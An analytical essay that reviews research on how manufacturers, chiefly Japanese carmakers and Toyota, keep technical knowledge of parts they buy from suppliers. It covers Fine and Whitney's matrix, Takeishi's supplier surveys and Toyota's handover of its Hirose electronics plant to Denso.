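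Now suppose the shafts are for a quiet, expensive saloon, and the prototype shudders when it accelerates. The cause may be the shaft, the engine mounts, the tyres or some combination. A carmaker that knows how to make shafts can work out whether to change the joint or soften the mounts, and then tell the supplier what to do. It may also have an advantage over rivals that buy the same shaft but do not know how to make it work in their cars.

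A carmaker without this knowledge is in the worst situation. The supplier can show that the shaft meets the specification, and the supplier may be right. The carmaker does not know what to ask for instead, so it tries one change after another while the launch is delayed. Fiat had much the same experience in the 1990s, when its suppliers' parts had to be redesigned.

According to Fine and Whitney, the most important skill for a firm to keep is the ability to tell which cell it is in. This is good advice, but the firms that most need it may know too little to follow it. Someone who knows little about half shafts would probably assume that they were as easy to separate from the saloon as from the van. Whitney's slides list questions to ask before outsourcing, including how sensitive the product's performance is to the details of the bought-in item. A firm that can answer that question already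 knows quite a lot about the item.

Whitney also replaces the matrix's two rows with a scale of six steps. The scale runs from commodities that a firm can order from a catalogue, through parts that it must integrate with others, to items with many closely connected characteristics, which require in-house decisions and trade-offs. According to Whitney, the firm needs more knowledge of integration at each step. The scale is more realistic than a choice between separable and integral, since most parts fall in the middle. But the engineers who fixed the half shafts also knew how to make one, so a buyer near the far end of the scale may need component knowledge too.

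### Can a buyer lose control of a part it understands?

In the matrix, buying separable parts without knowledge of them is a trap, which seems to contradict the usual advice that the separable parts of a modular product are the best ones to outsource. Fine and Whitney explain this partly by the number of suppliers. A separable part is not always a commodity, and may come from only one or two firms.

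IBM's personal computer is a well-known example of dangerous dependence on suppliers. IBM chose a modular design and bought the microprocessor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Each supplier came to dominate its own market and then expanded into neighbouring ones. Intel began to design and assemble motherboards, which computer makers had previously done themselves, and Microsoft moved into application software and network services.

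The example does not fit the matrix very well, though. IBM had previously supplied all the main parts of its computers and kept up a broad knowledge of them, so it presumably knew a lot about processors and operating systems and was closer to being dependent for capacity. It lost control because its suppliers could sell the same parts to its competitors, and because customers came to care more about those parts than about who had assembled the computer. IBM might have foreseen this with better in-house knowledge, but that knowledge alone would not have given it any rights over Intel's processors.

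The Systems Thinker's *Are Your Decisions Today Creating Your Future Competitors?* distinguishes three risks of relying on a supplier. The supplier may spread a company's technology to that company's rivals, the company may rely so heavily on one supplier that it cannot negotiate, or it may save money on a part and then spend more making the part work in the product. Knowledge of the part helps most with the third risk. It helps with negotiation only if the company can also find another source, and it does little to stop a supplier from selling to competitors.

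Electronics is a useful test because its parts are easy to separate. Sturgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Risks of Value Chain Modularity*, calls it perhaps the best case of an industry that divides neatly between firms. Yet he focuses on the risks that a few suppliers come to dominate and that buyers and suppliers become locked in to each other. Standard interfaces therefore do not guarantee that a buyer can switch suppliers easily.

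A firm can also move from one cell to another without changing what it buys. American consumer-electronics companies first hired Japanese firms to put components onto circuit boards, work the American companies had presumably been able to do themselves. The Japanese firms learned from this work, developed components and then whole products, and eventually replaced their customers. Fine and Whitney say this happened with transistor radios, then black-and-white televisions and then colour ones. The American companies may have depended on their suppliers for capacity at first, but they came to depend on them for knowledge.

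The product may also change. Whitney notes that faster processors gave off so much heat that Intel had to work closely with computer designers on cooling. An assembler could still plug the processor into a standard socket, but could no longer ignore how it affected the rest of the machine. Like Chesbrough and Kusunoki, Fine and Whitney think that industries move back and forth between integral and modular products, so no outsourcing policy is likely to suit a firm for long. When in doubt, they lean towards keeping technological knowledge in-house.

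### Speculation and costs

Fine and Whitney call their views "somewhat speculative" and say that it remains to be seen how much of the paper is true. They drew on company visits, interviews, student internships and earlier research. This is a reasonable way to find out how managers think about outsourcing, but they did not compare the results of buyers that knew more with those of buyers that knew less, as Takeishi later did for Japanese carmakers. The matrix therefore doesn't show how much worse the worst situation is than the others, or how often firms fall into the trap.

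Fine and Whitney also rely heavily on a comparison between Japanese and American companies. The Japanese firms they observed bought many of their parts but made much of their own factory equipment and design software, while American firms tended to do the opposite. They suggest that Toyota did this deliberately, because equipment is harder than car parts to separate from the rest of the business. Buying equipment it did not understand would put Toyota in the worst cell of the matrix.

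This is plausible, and people Fine and Whitney interviewed said that companies that build equipment are also better at buying it. But there are other explanations, some of which Fine and Whitney raise. Managers at Nippondenso, Toyota's main electronics supplier, told them there were too few dependable equipment makers. Toyota may also have kept work in-house that outside firms could have done more cheaply. Its success with cars does not settle the matter, because it differed from its American rivals in many other ways.

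Fine and Whitney also list many drawbacks of doing too much in-house. The investment may earn a poor return, managers may struggle to run too many different activities, and an internal supplier that faces no competition may become complacent. A technical breakthrough can also make in-house skills obsolete.

Most of these are drawbacks of making a part, and a firm that only keeps the knowledge avoids some of them. It needs no factory and has no internal supplier to protect, but it still has to pay engineers whose expertise overlaps with the supplier's. These engineers may insist on the methods they know when the supplier has found a better one. They also take up management attention, which Fine and Whitney see as one of the main things a firm saves by buying a separable part. A buyer that tried to keep all nine skills for every part would lose much of that saving.

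Fine and Whitney do not estimate any of these costs, so their preference for keeping knowledge when in doubt is a judgement about risk. They had seen Japanese companies duplicate existing equipment by building their own with no unusual technical features. By 1994 even Toyota appeared interested in outsourcing some of its equipment-making because money was tight.

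## Does a carmaker's knowledge of a part improve what its supplier designs?

If Fine and Whitney are right, two carmakers that buy the same kind of part from the same supplier should get different results when one understands the part better. Suppliers are well placed to notice such differences. In a 1995 survey by Jeffrey Liker and colleagues, which Takeishi cites, about 22 per cent of American subsystem suppliers said their customers lacked technical knowledge, compared with about 9 per cent of Japanese suppliers and about 5 per cent of Toyota's suppliers.

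These figures fit the view that Japanese carmakers, and Toyota in particular, knew an unusual amount about the parts they bought. But complaints are a rough measure of knowledge, because a supplier that depends on one customer for most of its sales may be reluctant to call that customer ignorant. The figures also don't show whether suppliers designed worse parts for the customers they complained about, which Takeishi tried to find out.

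### Asking the suppliers

He approached 15 parts makers that each sold to at least seven Japanese carmakers, including four of the five largest. Nine agreed to take part, and in April 1997 he sent them a questionnaire. Each supplier picked one recent black-box project for each of its main customers, which gave 45 projects. The parts came from the engines, brakes, chassis, bodies and electrical systems of cars launched between 1989 and 1997. On average, the supplier had made 73 per cent of the detailed drawings. The person who had run each project, such as its chief engineer, answered the questions.

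A carmaker could hardly have answered these questions, because it does not know how well its rivals understand the same part. A supplier that works with several carmakers can compare their knowledge of it. The supplier can also judge how its design for one car ranks against the parts in competing models, some of which it probably also made.

Takeishi decided what to ask by interviewing people at carmakers and suppliers about what a carmaker's engineers should know, and arrived at 18 items. For each item, the supplier rated the knowledge of the carmaker's engineers against that of its own, on a scale from 1 (much lower) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much higher).

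He then reduced the 18 items to two measures with principal component analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. The measure of component knowledge was the average of fifteen items about the part itself, including its materials, durability, manufacturing process and labour costs. The measure of architectural knowledge was the average of the other three, which covered how the part fits physically with neighbouring parts, how it works with them, and how easily the carmaker can assemble it into the car.

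This definition of architectural knowledge is narrower than Henderson and Clark's, because it covers the links between one part and the rest of the car but not the layout of the whole car. The measure also uses only three questions, so it is probably the less reliable of the two. Still, the answers divided roughly as Henderson and Clark would have expected, which gives their distinction some support.

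The supplier rated the quality of the design on 13 aspects, such as performance, weight, cost and durability. It said how satisfied it was with each one and how the part compared with the same type of part in competing cars.

### Removing the differences between suppliers

Some suppliers are better at design than others, some parts are harder to design, and some engineers give higher scores. A simple comparison of all 45 projects would mix up these differences with the effect of the carmaker's knowledge. Takeishi removed these differences by centring the scores, which means subtracting each supplier's average score for all its customers from the score it gave each carmaker.

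Here is an invented example in which a brake maker and a lamp maker have each designed a part for carmakers A and B.

| Supplier and customer | Knowledge | Quality | Centred knowledge | Centred quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake maker, carmaker A | 2 | 4.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Brake maker, carmaker B | 3 | 4.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Lamp maker, carmaker A | 3 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Lamp maker, carmaker B | 4 | 3.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

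When each supplier's scores are centred on that supplier's own average, the customer that knew one point more got a design that was 0.4 points better, and this holds for both suppliers. The original scores suggest that knowledge is harmful, because the lamp maker's customers score higher on knowledge than the brake maker's and lower on design. But the lamp maker may just be a stricter judge, and centring removes that difference.

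Centring does not correct for differences between the carmakers. In the example, carmaker B may be a better-run company that would have got better parts even if its engineers had known less. One supplier in the study did not name the customers for its six projects, so researchers could not fully correct for such differences by comparing each carmaker with itself. Centring also reduces the variation in the data, which can distort statistical tests. Takeishi tried two other ways of allowing for differences between suppliers and reports similar results.

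### How much knowledge mattered

He next ran a series of regressions. A regression estimates how much one quantity changes with another while other factors stay the same. The other factors here were:

- how early and thoroughly the carmaker and supplier solved problems together
- how often they visited each other
- how much of the supplier's sales went to the carmaker
- whether the carmaker owned shares in the supplier
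- whether the technology was new to the supplier
- how much the project used computer-aided design and engineering.

The table gives the knowledge coefficients from the version Takeishi submitted to a journal in 1999. The standard error shows roughly how far off an estimate could be by chance, so an estimate less than about twice its standard error is hard to tell from zero.

| Effect on design quality | Coefficient | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
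|---|---|---|---|
| All knowledge | 0.297 | 0.137 | Yes, at 5% |
| Component knowledge | 0.115 | 0.095 | No |
| Architectural knowledge | 0.173 | 0.081 | Yes, at 5% |
| All knowledge: extra effect when the technology is new | 1.274 | 0.484 | Yes, at 5% |
| Component knowledge: extra effect when the technology is new | 0.683 | 0.352 | Only at 10% |
| Architectural knowledge: extra effect when the technology is new | 0.579 | 0.476 | No |

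The figure for all knowledge means that a carmaker whose engineers scored one point higher got a design that scored about 0.3 points higher, a moderate effect. The other factors explained about 37 per cent of the variation in quality, after an adjustment for the number of factors, and adding knowledge raised this to 42 per cent. A supplier's sales manager said in an interview, "Sometimes a component developed for one automaker is better than for another." He gave the carmakers' different knowledge of how parts work together as one reason.

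The evidence linking better designs to frequent visits was stronger than the evidence linking them to the carmaker's knowledge. The coefficient for visits was about four times its standard error, while the one for knowledge was only about twice. Joint problem-solving and a supplier's dependence on the carmaker for sales were also associated with better designs. A carmaker that wants better parts quickly might therefore send its engineers to the supplier more often before trying to teach them more about the part.

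But the regression may underestimate the effect of knowledge, because knowledge is hard to separate from good problem-solving. A project scored well on problem-solving if, for example, the carmaker's early requirements took full account of the neighbouring parts and its first target price used accurate cost data. Only a carmaker that understood the part could do this. The regression holds problem-solving constant, so its estimate leaves out some of the benefit of knowledge.

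### Ordinary projects and new technology

The published version, *Knowledge Partitioning in the Interfirm Division of Labor* (2002), concludes more specifically that in an ordinary project the carmaker needs architectural knowledge more than component knowledge, because the supplier can provide the latter. When the technology is new to the supplier, the carmaker also needs a good deal of component knowledge, because the two companies have to solve problems that are new to both.

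An interview supports this. A supplier's sales manager told Takeishi about a carmaker that had begun to leave more of the design to his company. The carmaker could not evaluate the latest technology in the part, and he said it had always been behind other leading carmakers in installing new components.

The survey is weak evidence that architectural knowledge matters more than component knowledge in ordinary projects. Across all the projects, the coefficients for the two kinds of knowledge differ by only 0.058, which is less than the standard error of either. Only one is statistically significant, but that does not show that they differ from each other. When the model also allowed the effect of knowledge to vary with the newness of the technology, the basic coefficients fell to 0.092 for architectural knowledge and 0.019 for component knowledge, and neither was clearly different from zero.

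There is better evidence that knowledge of some kind matters more when technology is new. Kapoor and Adner's data on memory chips could not show this. In the carmakers' projects, new technology tended to go with lower quality scores, but much less so where the carmaker's engineers knew a lot. Allowing for this difference raised the share of variation explained from 42 to 50 per cent.

It is harder to say which kind of knowledge made the difference. The extra effects of component and architectural knowledge, 0.683 and 0.579, are close and both imprecise. Takeishi has two better arguments for component knowledge. When he added the extra effects to the model one at a time, only the one for component knowledge significantly improved it. When he allowed for how widely each score varied, the effect of component knowledge was 50 per cent larger than that of architectural knowledge.

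In the 2001 revision, Takeishi puts this second figure at 100 per cent. He centred every variable by subtraction in that version, whereas in 1999 he had divided some of them by the supplier's average. The direction was the same both times, but the estimate is not very stable if it can double between two versions of one paper. A carmaker could reasonably conclude that it should have component experts on a project with new technology, but not that it can do without them on all other projects.

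### Can a supplier judge both the customer and the part?

Forty-five projects is a small sample for such detailed questions. Centring makes each supplier's scores sum to zero, which leaves only 36 independent comparisons, and the largest model estimates the effects of ten variables from them. Only some of the projects involved new technology, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result about new technology.

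The suppliers also chose the projects, and Takeishi warns that they may have picked their best work or the projects they knew most about. If they picked only successes, the projects would resemble one another more than usual, and the study might understate the benefit of knowledge. But if an engineer picked a big success for one customer and a big failure for another, the study might overstate the benefit. Most of the suppliers were also Japan's largest or second-largest makers of their type of part, and all had worked with their customers for more than ten years. Weaker or newer suppliers might need more help from the carmaker.

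A more serious problem is that the same person rated both the carmaker's knowledge and the quality of the design. An engineer who had enjoyed a project might remember the carmaker's people as well informed and the part as a good one. The three items for architectural knowledge also appear, almost unchanged, among the 13 aspects of quality, as do several of the items for component knowledge, such as durability and cost.

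Takeishi replies that the suppliers were best placed to judge, had been promised strict confidentiality, and were rating another company rather than their own colleagues. At each supplier he also asked someone who knew most of the customers, usually the head of engineering, to look for strange answers and correct them. This may have caught some mistakes, but the head of engineering could have shared the project engineer's liking for a customer.

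A better defence is that carmakers' scores for component knowledge and architectural knowledge were almost unrelated. If engineers had simply given high marks to the customers they liked, carmakers that scored high on one should also have scored high on the other, so the engineers were apparently judging each kind of knowledge separately. Their opinion of the design may still have influenced both scores, and only a measure of quality from another source, such as warranty claims, could show whether it did.

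The supplier rated the knowledge of the carmaker's engineers after the project was over, so the rating would not show whether that knowledge came before the project's success. Some of it could be a result of a good project, because engineers learn about a part during the work and may learn more when the work goes well.

### Coordination inside the carmaker

Takeishi (2001), in *Bridging inter‐ and intra‐firm boundaries*, used the same data to study how carmakers organise the work, and found that a carmaker had to coordinate well both with the supplier and internally to get a better part. For example, a brake supplier may need to move a pipe into space that the suspension engineers want. The supplier can point out this conflict to the carmaker, which alone can settle it. Takeishi concludes that outsourcing does not work well "without extensive internal effort."

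This suggests that a carmaker's engineers need time and authority as well as knowledge, which agrees with Fiat's experience of having component experts who were not working on its car projects. The answers came from the same nine suppliers, though, so they do not independently support the survey's findings about knowledge.

The closest later research is Lee and Veloso's 2005 paper, which found that carmakers moved into inventing components when they faced uncertainty about emission controls. This fits the survey's suggestion that carmakers need component knowledge when technology is new. People Takeishi interviewed said that suppliers also needed more architectural knowledge in projects with new technology, and that it helped them win design competitions, but the survey could not test this. Lee and Veloso counted inventions and did not rate the resulting parts, so their work does not replicate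 the survey's main finding.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies outside the car industry. Takeishi chose cars partly because they are a fairly integral product. He expected the buyer's knowledge to matter less for a modular one, and called for studies of products with other architectures. Repeating the survey among computer makers' suppliers would be a fair test of whether standard interfaces can replace a buyer's knowledge.

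### Do carmakers know less when suppliers do the design?

Even if a carmaker's knowledge of a part makes the part better, the carmaker would have difficulty keeping that knowledge once a supplier did most of the designing. In March 1999 Takahiro Fujimoto, Takashi Matsuo and Takeishi asked Japanese parts suppliers to rate, from 1 (not very much) to 5 (very much), how much their main customer knew about the part they supplied.

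| Who designed the part | Answers | Component knowledge | Architectural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carmaker | 16 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| The supplier, from the carmaker's basic design (black box) | 128 | 3.61 | 3.89 |
| The supplier alone | 6 | 2.71 | 3.09 |

Carmakers knew less about parts that suppliers designed. Their knowledge of the part itself (component knowledge) fell further than their knowledge of how it works with other parts (architectural knowledge). Takeishi was more surprised that architectural knowledge fell at all, because the carmaker still had to make the part work with the rest of the car. He suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are partly mixed together in an integral product, whose parts depend closely on one another. For instance, an engineer who no longer knows how a shock absorber works inside will find it harder to predict how it will affect the steering.

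The survey compares different parts at one time, so it does not show that any carmaker lost knowledge it once had. Carmakers may have left some parts to suppliers because they had never understood those parts, as Toyota did with electronics. The figures for parts that suppliers designed alone come from only six answers. Each supplier described its main customer, which it probably worked with most closely, so other customers may have known less than the scores suggest.

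An engineer at one carmaker told Takeishi that his company got some very good designs in the first few years after it handed certain parts over to suppliers. Then, he said, its own engineers' knowledge faded, and the designs improved less than the company had expected. If this is common, a firm that judges outsourcing by its first few years will be too optimistic, because in those years it is still using what its engineers learned when they did the work themselves.

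### The trade-off between the two kinds of knowledge

A carmaker may also have to give up some knowledge of individual parts to learn more about how they affect each other, or the reverse. Engineers who move from one part to another learn how the parts interact but have less time to master any of them. Those who spend twenty years on brakes know brakes well but learn less about how they affect the rest of the car. *Knowledge Partitioning in the Interfirm Division of Labor* describes a trade-off between these two kinds of knowledge.

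The figures barely support this. The correlation between the two scores was −0.152, where −1 would mean that one score fell in exact proportion as the other rose. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about one time in three. The argument from engineers' careers is plausible, but the survey shows only that carmakers strong in one kind were not usually strong in the other.

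Even without a trade-off, spending on component knowledge is hard to justify. According to Takeishi, this knowledge is most useful while a technology is new. Afterwards it gives a carmaker much less of an advantage, because rivals can dismantle the finished part or learn about it from a shared supplier. Some suppliers deliberately passed information from one carmaker to another. But a carmaker needs its experts in place when the next new technology arrives, so it has to keep them even if they make little difference to the ordinary projects in between.

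Takeishi accepts that some carmakers could sensibly choose not to invest in component knowledge. They could let others adopt new components first, rely on suppliers' expertise, and spend the money on architectural knowledge and close contact with suppliers. A carmaker that wants to lead in technology and also do well in ordinary projects needs both kinds of knowledge. At least one carmaker in the survey scored higher than the others on both, and it used job rotation, specialist careers, training and written records.

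## How do manufacturers keep knowledge of parts they do not make?

Engineers learn much of what they know about a part by designing it, so a carmaker that leaves the design to a supplier needs another way to teach its engineers. When Takeishi asked one carmaker how its engineers usually learned about a part after switching from another part, the answer was, "They learn from suppliers." This costs little, but he doubts that it teaches engineers enough to evaluate a supplier. For example, an engineer who learned all they know about brakes from one brake maker has little basis for judging whether another brake maker's approach is better.

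### The carmaker that scored highest

The carmaker that Takeishi calls A3, whose engineers scored highest on both component and architectural knowledge, did much more to keep that knowledge. To find out what it did differently, he interviewed engineers and surveyed eight Japanese carmakers in July 1997. He asked the engineers in charge of eight types of part at each carmaker about their careers, and 63 replied.

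The carmaker A3 required its engineers to move from one part to another. Engineers who had never moved could not become managers unless they had chosen to be specialists. All the A3 engineers in the survey had previously designed a part connected with their current one, compared with half of those at another carmaker.

Many other carmakers also thought rotation was important, but they rotated engineers inconsistently because their engineering department managers did not want to lose experienced people. Work became slower and worse when those people left. A3 overcame such objections by making promotion depend on rotation, though its departments presumably still lost some efficiency.

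The carmaker A3 preserved its engineers' knowledge of components by usually keeping them in the same division when they changed parts. A chassis engineer rarely moved to engines or bodies, so some of what he knew about his old part was still useful for the new one. He could also read the design standards and reports that his predecessors had written, and take an internal class on the new part. None of the other carmakers offered such classes.

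A3's appraisals also encouraged engineers to learn about individual parts. Superiors judged engineers more on their contribution to a part's technology than on how well they coordinated the part with the rest of the car, partly because one engineer's contribution is easier to see in a brake than in a whole car. A3 gave contributions to part technology more weight than any other carmaker in the survey did.

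Such appraisals could lead engineers to neglect the rest of the car. But engineers at A3 had already learned about neighbouring parts through rotation. A3's product managers were also each responsible for a whole car and settled conflicts between departments. They had more power relative to department managers than product managers at the other carmakers did.

Finally, A3 let engineers choose to stay with one part for a very long time and still be promoted. No other carmaker in the survey offered both kinds of career. But A3 had introduced the specialist career only recently, so it probably explains little of the knowledge that suppliers noticed in earlier projects.

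According to Takeishi, none of these practices requires special investment. They mainly take engineers' time, and engineers under pressure to finish a car tend to put off writing down what they have learned. The practices are also hard to copy one at a time. Engineers might know no part well if a carmaker adopted only A3's rotation, and might ignore the rest of the car if it adopted only A3's appraisals.

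This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one company, A3, whose scores came from a handful of projects. A3 may simply have hired better engineers. Takeishi calls the evidence "somewhat anecdotal." A better test would measure what a carmaker's engineers knew before and after it adopted one of these practices.

Takeishi acknowledges that he can't fully explain how engineers learn about a part without designing it. Rotation, classes and reports spread knowledge among A3's engineers, but somebody has to acquire it first. If nobody at a carmaker designs brakes any more, its reports on brakes will eventually be out of date.

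### Doing some of the work

Takeishi's interviews suggested a few ways for carmakers to keep knowledge of parts they do not make. Their engineers can question the supplier more closely, or solve problems with its engineers so that the supplier shows more of its technology. They can also do part of the design themselves in parallel with the supplier, which Takeishi calls "shadow engineering." For example, an engineer might calculate how hot a brake disc will get before looking at the supplier's figure. If the two figures differ, the engineer has to find out why.

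Shadow engineering helps a carmaker keep the ability to do calculations as well as read the results, but the carmaker pays for the same work twice. Takeishi mentions the practice only briefly and does not measure its effect. Fiat's template cars apply the same idea and are more fully documented.

A firm can also make some of the parts it needs and buy the rest, which researchers call concurrent sourcing. A carmaker that makes a fifth of its half shafts, for instance, knows from its own factory what they cost and how many it has to scrap. But the carmaker and its supplier may both lose economies of scale by dividing the work.

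Researchers have studied concurrent sourcing more systematically than the other practices. *Complementarity, capabilities, and the boundaries of the firm* (Parmigiani and Mitchell, 2009) examines components that complement one another. Traditional theories suggest that a firm will make such components itself, while research on modularity suggests that it can buy them. Parmigiani and Mitchell argue that firms are more likely to do both when they share expertise about the components internally or with their suppliers. They conclude that firms often need to make a part to know it, but can buy some of what they need if they have enough expertise.

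If Parmigiani and Mitchell are right, many firms that stop making a part altogether will eventually stop understanding it, which challenges the idea that a firm can keep knowledge without production. But they use expertise to explain which firms both make and buy the same part, and a firm may do both because it already has the expertise. Researchers would have to follow firms after they stopped producing to find out whether production preserves knowledge, and compare firms that kept different shares of production to find out how much is enough.

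Firms also make and buy the same part for reasons other than learning. Parmigiani (2007), in *Why do firms both make and buy?*, surveyed small manufacturers and found some support for three explanations, based on the costs of dealing with suppliers, on conventional economics and on firms' capabilities. *How does concurrent sourcing affect performance?* proposes, without testing it, that the practice helps most when volumes and technology are uncertain, the part is hard to separate from others, and both the firm and its suppliers are capable.

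Some firms buy parts but build their own production equipment. Fine and Whitney heard in interviews that these firms have a better understanding of what their machines can do, can design products to suit the machines, and usually keep them running better. Honda tried new engine-machining equipment in its Japanese plants for a year and then in its American plants for another before selling it to anyone else. Fine and Whitney say this kept Honda's competitors three years behind.

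Building equipment can take many experts. Toshiba's semiconductor business built its own advanced lithography machines for research before similar ones were on the market. It had about ten times as many technical experts in its lithography research group as an American semiconductor business of similar size. The knowledge it gained was mainly about its own production, just as a carmaker that builds assembly robots will learn a lot about assembling cars but little about the inside of a brake it buys finished.

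### Learning from finished parts and from suppliers' engineers

A detailed test specification preserves knowledge of what a good part has to do, and engineers can add a test whenever a part fails in a new way. The Japanese carmaker in Fine and Whitney's half-shaft case had such tests, but it also had experience making shafts. A company that kept only the tests could still reject a bad shaft, but might not be able to help fix it.

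Engineers can take apart a rival's product to learn what it is made of and how it is put together, which also helps them estimate its cost. This is a good way to catch up, but it comes too late for a carmaker that wants to be first with a new technology. The finished part also doesn't show which designs the rival tried and rejected.

Manufacturers can learn about parts they do not make from engineers on loan from their suppliers. *Keiretsu, Governance, and Learning* (Ahmadjian and Lincoln, 2000) says that Japanese companies commonly exchange engineers with their suppliers, partly because the custom of long-term employment makes it hard to hire experienced people from other companies. However, the supplier has to agree, and it may be less willing if its customer wants to learn enough to compete with it, as Toyota did in electronics.

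### Toyota builds an electronics plant

Toyota had long relied on Denso, formerly Nippondenso, for electrical and electronic parts. Denso was a division of Toyota until 1949, and Toyota still owned about a quarter of it in 1999. Ahmadjian and Lincoln use interviews and Japanese press reports to describe how Toyota tried to reduce this dependence.

One of Toyota's problems was judging the prices of electronic parts. Twice a year, Japanese carmakers announce targets for price cuts and negotiate the price of every part with its supplier. To negotiate, a carmaker needs its own detailed estimate of the supplier's costs. Carmakers could usually make one for mechanical parts because they understood the technology. As electronics became more complicated, Toyota found it harder to tell whether the figures from its supplier Denso were right.

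Toyota opened its own electronics plant at Hirose in the late 1980s. By the time of the study, Hirose had engineering divisions for electronic parts, anti-lock brakes, navigation systems and semiconductors. Toyota recruited new graduates and, unusually for a Japanese company, experienced engineers from outside. Electrical engineers eventually made up 10 per cent of all its engineers and 30 per cent of its new engineering hires. These figures give some idea of how much hiring a large carmaker has to do to learn an unfamiliar technology.

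At first, university professors and Denso engineers taught Toyota's engineers electronics. Denso sent six engineers to Toyota in 1994 and none in 1995. A Toyota human resources manager told Ahmadjian and Lincoln, "We have graduated from the Denso phase." Others still thought Denso's training was better.

Toyota's engineers said their discussions with Denso improved as they learned more, because before that the engineers had sometimes asked naive questions. While Toyota was building the plant, one of its managers told a newspaper that it would now be able to push Denso to lower its prices, but this was a hope and does not show that prices fell. Denso's managers were less impressed with what Toyota had learned, and said in 1996 that Toyota was developing today's electronics while Denso was working on tomorrow's.

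Toyota might have got the expertise faster by buying control of Denso, but Ahmadjian and Lincoln argue that it wanted its own engineers to learn by doing the work. Toyota also benefited from Denso's independence. Denso learned about the rest of the industry by selling to other carmakers, which might have stopped buying from it if Toyota had controlled it. In 1997 Denso still supplied half of Toyota's electronic components, and Toyota saw its own plant as a second source.

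Even then, engineers at Hirose expected to close or shrink some of its operations once Toyota had mastered the technology, because suppliers were cheaper and more flexible. One said that if Toyota "totally understands a process it will spin it off and outsource it." This is a reasonable way to limit the cost of learning by doing, but it works only if the firm keeps the knowledge after it stops doing the work. Takeishi's interviews give some reason to doubt that it does.

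### What Toyota kept when it gave up the plant

About thirty years after opening Hirose, Toyota handed it over to Denso. Toyota announced the plan in June 2018 (Toyota, 2018), and under the contract, Denso took over the land, buildings, production equipment, software, drawings and development equipment on 1 April 2020 (Toyota, 2019). According to M Report's *Toyota Transfers Its Electronic Part Manufacturing to Denso*, the plant could make 800,000 power control units a year for hybrid and electric cars, and about 900 production staff were to move to Denso. Toyota also abolished its electronic parts division (Toyota, *TMC Announces Organizational, Senior Management, and Personnel Changes*, 2020).

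Toyota's main reason for consolidating electronics with Denso was the cost of duplication, because both companies were developing and producing electronic components. Just Auto's *Toyota and Denso to consolidate in electronics* reports that Toyota was dividing its businesses into "home" operations, at which it excelled, and "away" operations, where other companies in its group had better technology. It wanted to move the people and money it saved into new fields. Toyota's announcements do not estimate the savings, so we cannot compare them with what Toyota had gained from understanding electronics.

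The in-house plant may also have lacked an outside supplier's discipline. In Toyota Times' *To an all-new "Hirose" (Inauguration Speech at Denso Hirose Plant)* (2020), branch director Kazuhiro Takegahara recalled that people at Hirose had not really feared for their jobs when something went wrong. He said Denso's staff knew that one defective part could lose them an order. Toyota publishes Toyota Times, which was celebrating the handover, so the company had a reason to print such remarks. But they fit Fine and Whitney's warning that internal suppliers may become complacent.

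In 2018, Toyota planned to move only its development of parts for mass production to Denso, not its advanced development, which explores new technology. The 2019 contract refers more broadly to "development functions," so it is unclear how much advanced work stayed at Toyota.

Toyota kept a stake in semiconductor research. Toyota (2019) announced a joint venture with Denso, with about 500 employees, for research and advanced development of the chips used in cars. Denso was to own 51 per cent and Toyota 49 per cent. Toyota would contribute its knowledge of vehicles and be able to consider new chips while still planning a car. This is close to the minimum of exploratory and applied research that Granstrand and colleagues recommend.

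Toyota also kept some access to the people who knew the work. It lists several of Hirose's general managers as going to Denso on temporary transfer, so they might have returned later. The head of the abolished division remained at Toyota as a fellow in its powertrain business. Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, sat on Denso's board.

These arrangements should help Toyota follow what Denso is doing, but they are not evidence of how much Toyota's own engineers still understand. The engineers who learned electronics at Hirose will eventually retire, and their successors will not have worked in a Toyota electronics plant. Toyota built the plant partly so that it could estimate Denso's costs, and a good test of the successors' knowledge would be whether they can still do so.

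The timing of the handover is also surprising, because Toyoda said at the ceremony that electronic components, which Toyota had once regarded as accessories to the mechanical parts, were becoming central to the car and that software would decide which carmakers won. In Fine and Whitney's terms, electronics was becoming more integral just as Toyota risked becoming dependent for knowledge again. Denso belongs to Toyota's group and is unlikely to turn against it, which makes the dependence safer but does not help a Toyota engineer work out why a car's software and electronics are not working together.

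## Can a firm judge work it can no longer do itself?

Once its Hirose engineers retire, Toyota will still have to specify the electronics it buys from Denso and test what it receives. It may also have to judge how Denso did the work, because tests of a finished part can't always show whether it is sound. Fine and Whitney include specifying and testing among a buyer's minimum skills but do not list judging the supplier's process separately.

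### What a good test result leaves open

Suppose a supplier welds the steel brackets that hold a truck's suspension to its frame. The buyer's engineer has to specify the steel, the size of the weld, the loads it must carry and which small flaws are acceptable. The engineer can copy much of this from published standards, but one who has never watched a welder at work may draw a joint that the torch can't reach.

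When the brackets arrive, an inspector can measure the welds and pull on one with twice its normal load. If the weld holds, it can carry that load once, but a small crack inside may still grow a little every time the truck hits a bump, until the bracket breaks years later. X-rays are good at finding gas bubbles but can miss a thin crack that lies across the beam, because the rays pass through almost as much metal there as elsewhere. Ultrasound finds many of these cracks if the inspector aims the probe well and reads the echoes correctly. In some steels, hydrogen that gets into the hot metal can also crack the weld hours or days after it cools, so a weld may crack after it has passed inspection.

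Cutting the weld open would reveal more, but it would destroy the bracket. Manufacturers therefore make trial welds at particular settings, cut those open, and have the welder use the same settings on the real parts. The trial results apply to the real brackets only if the welder follows the procedure. Damp welding rods, for example, are a source of hydrogen. A buyer's engineer who visits the factory and sees an open box of rods on a wet floor can learn something about the brackets that an X-ray might not show, but only if the engineer knows enough about welding to recognize the problem.

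### Where the skill comes from

*Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001) describes similar problems in aircraft production. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer who had seen the decline of Douglas Aircraft, presented the paper at an internal symposium.

Hart-Smith argues that a specification for a supplier has to be more complete and precise than one for the firm's own factory. People in the same company can fix an omission as they go along, while a supplier may want to change the contract. Outsourcing therefore requires better specifications, but it also takes away the production work from which engineers learned to write them. He asks where the skill will come from once that work has gone.

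He also gives examples of inspection that failed. Sometimes large sections of an aircraft would not fit together because earlier steps had used up the permitted variation. If five sections joined end to end may each be one millimetre too long, all five can pass inspection and the assembly can still be five millimetres too long. In other cases, the aircraft maker's inspectors missed an error in a production tool and accepted it. Such errors cost even more to fix than mistakes in a drawing.

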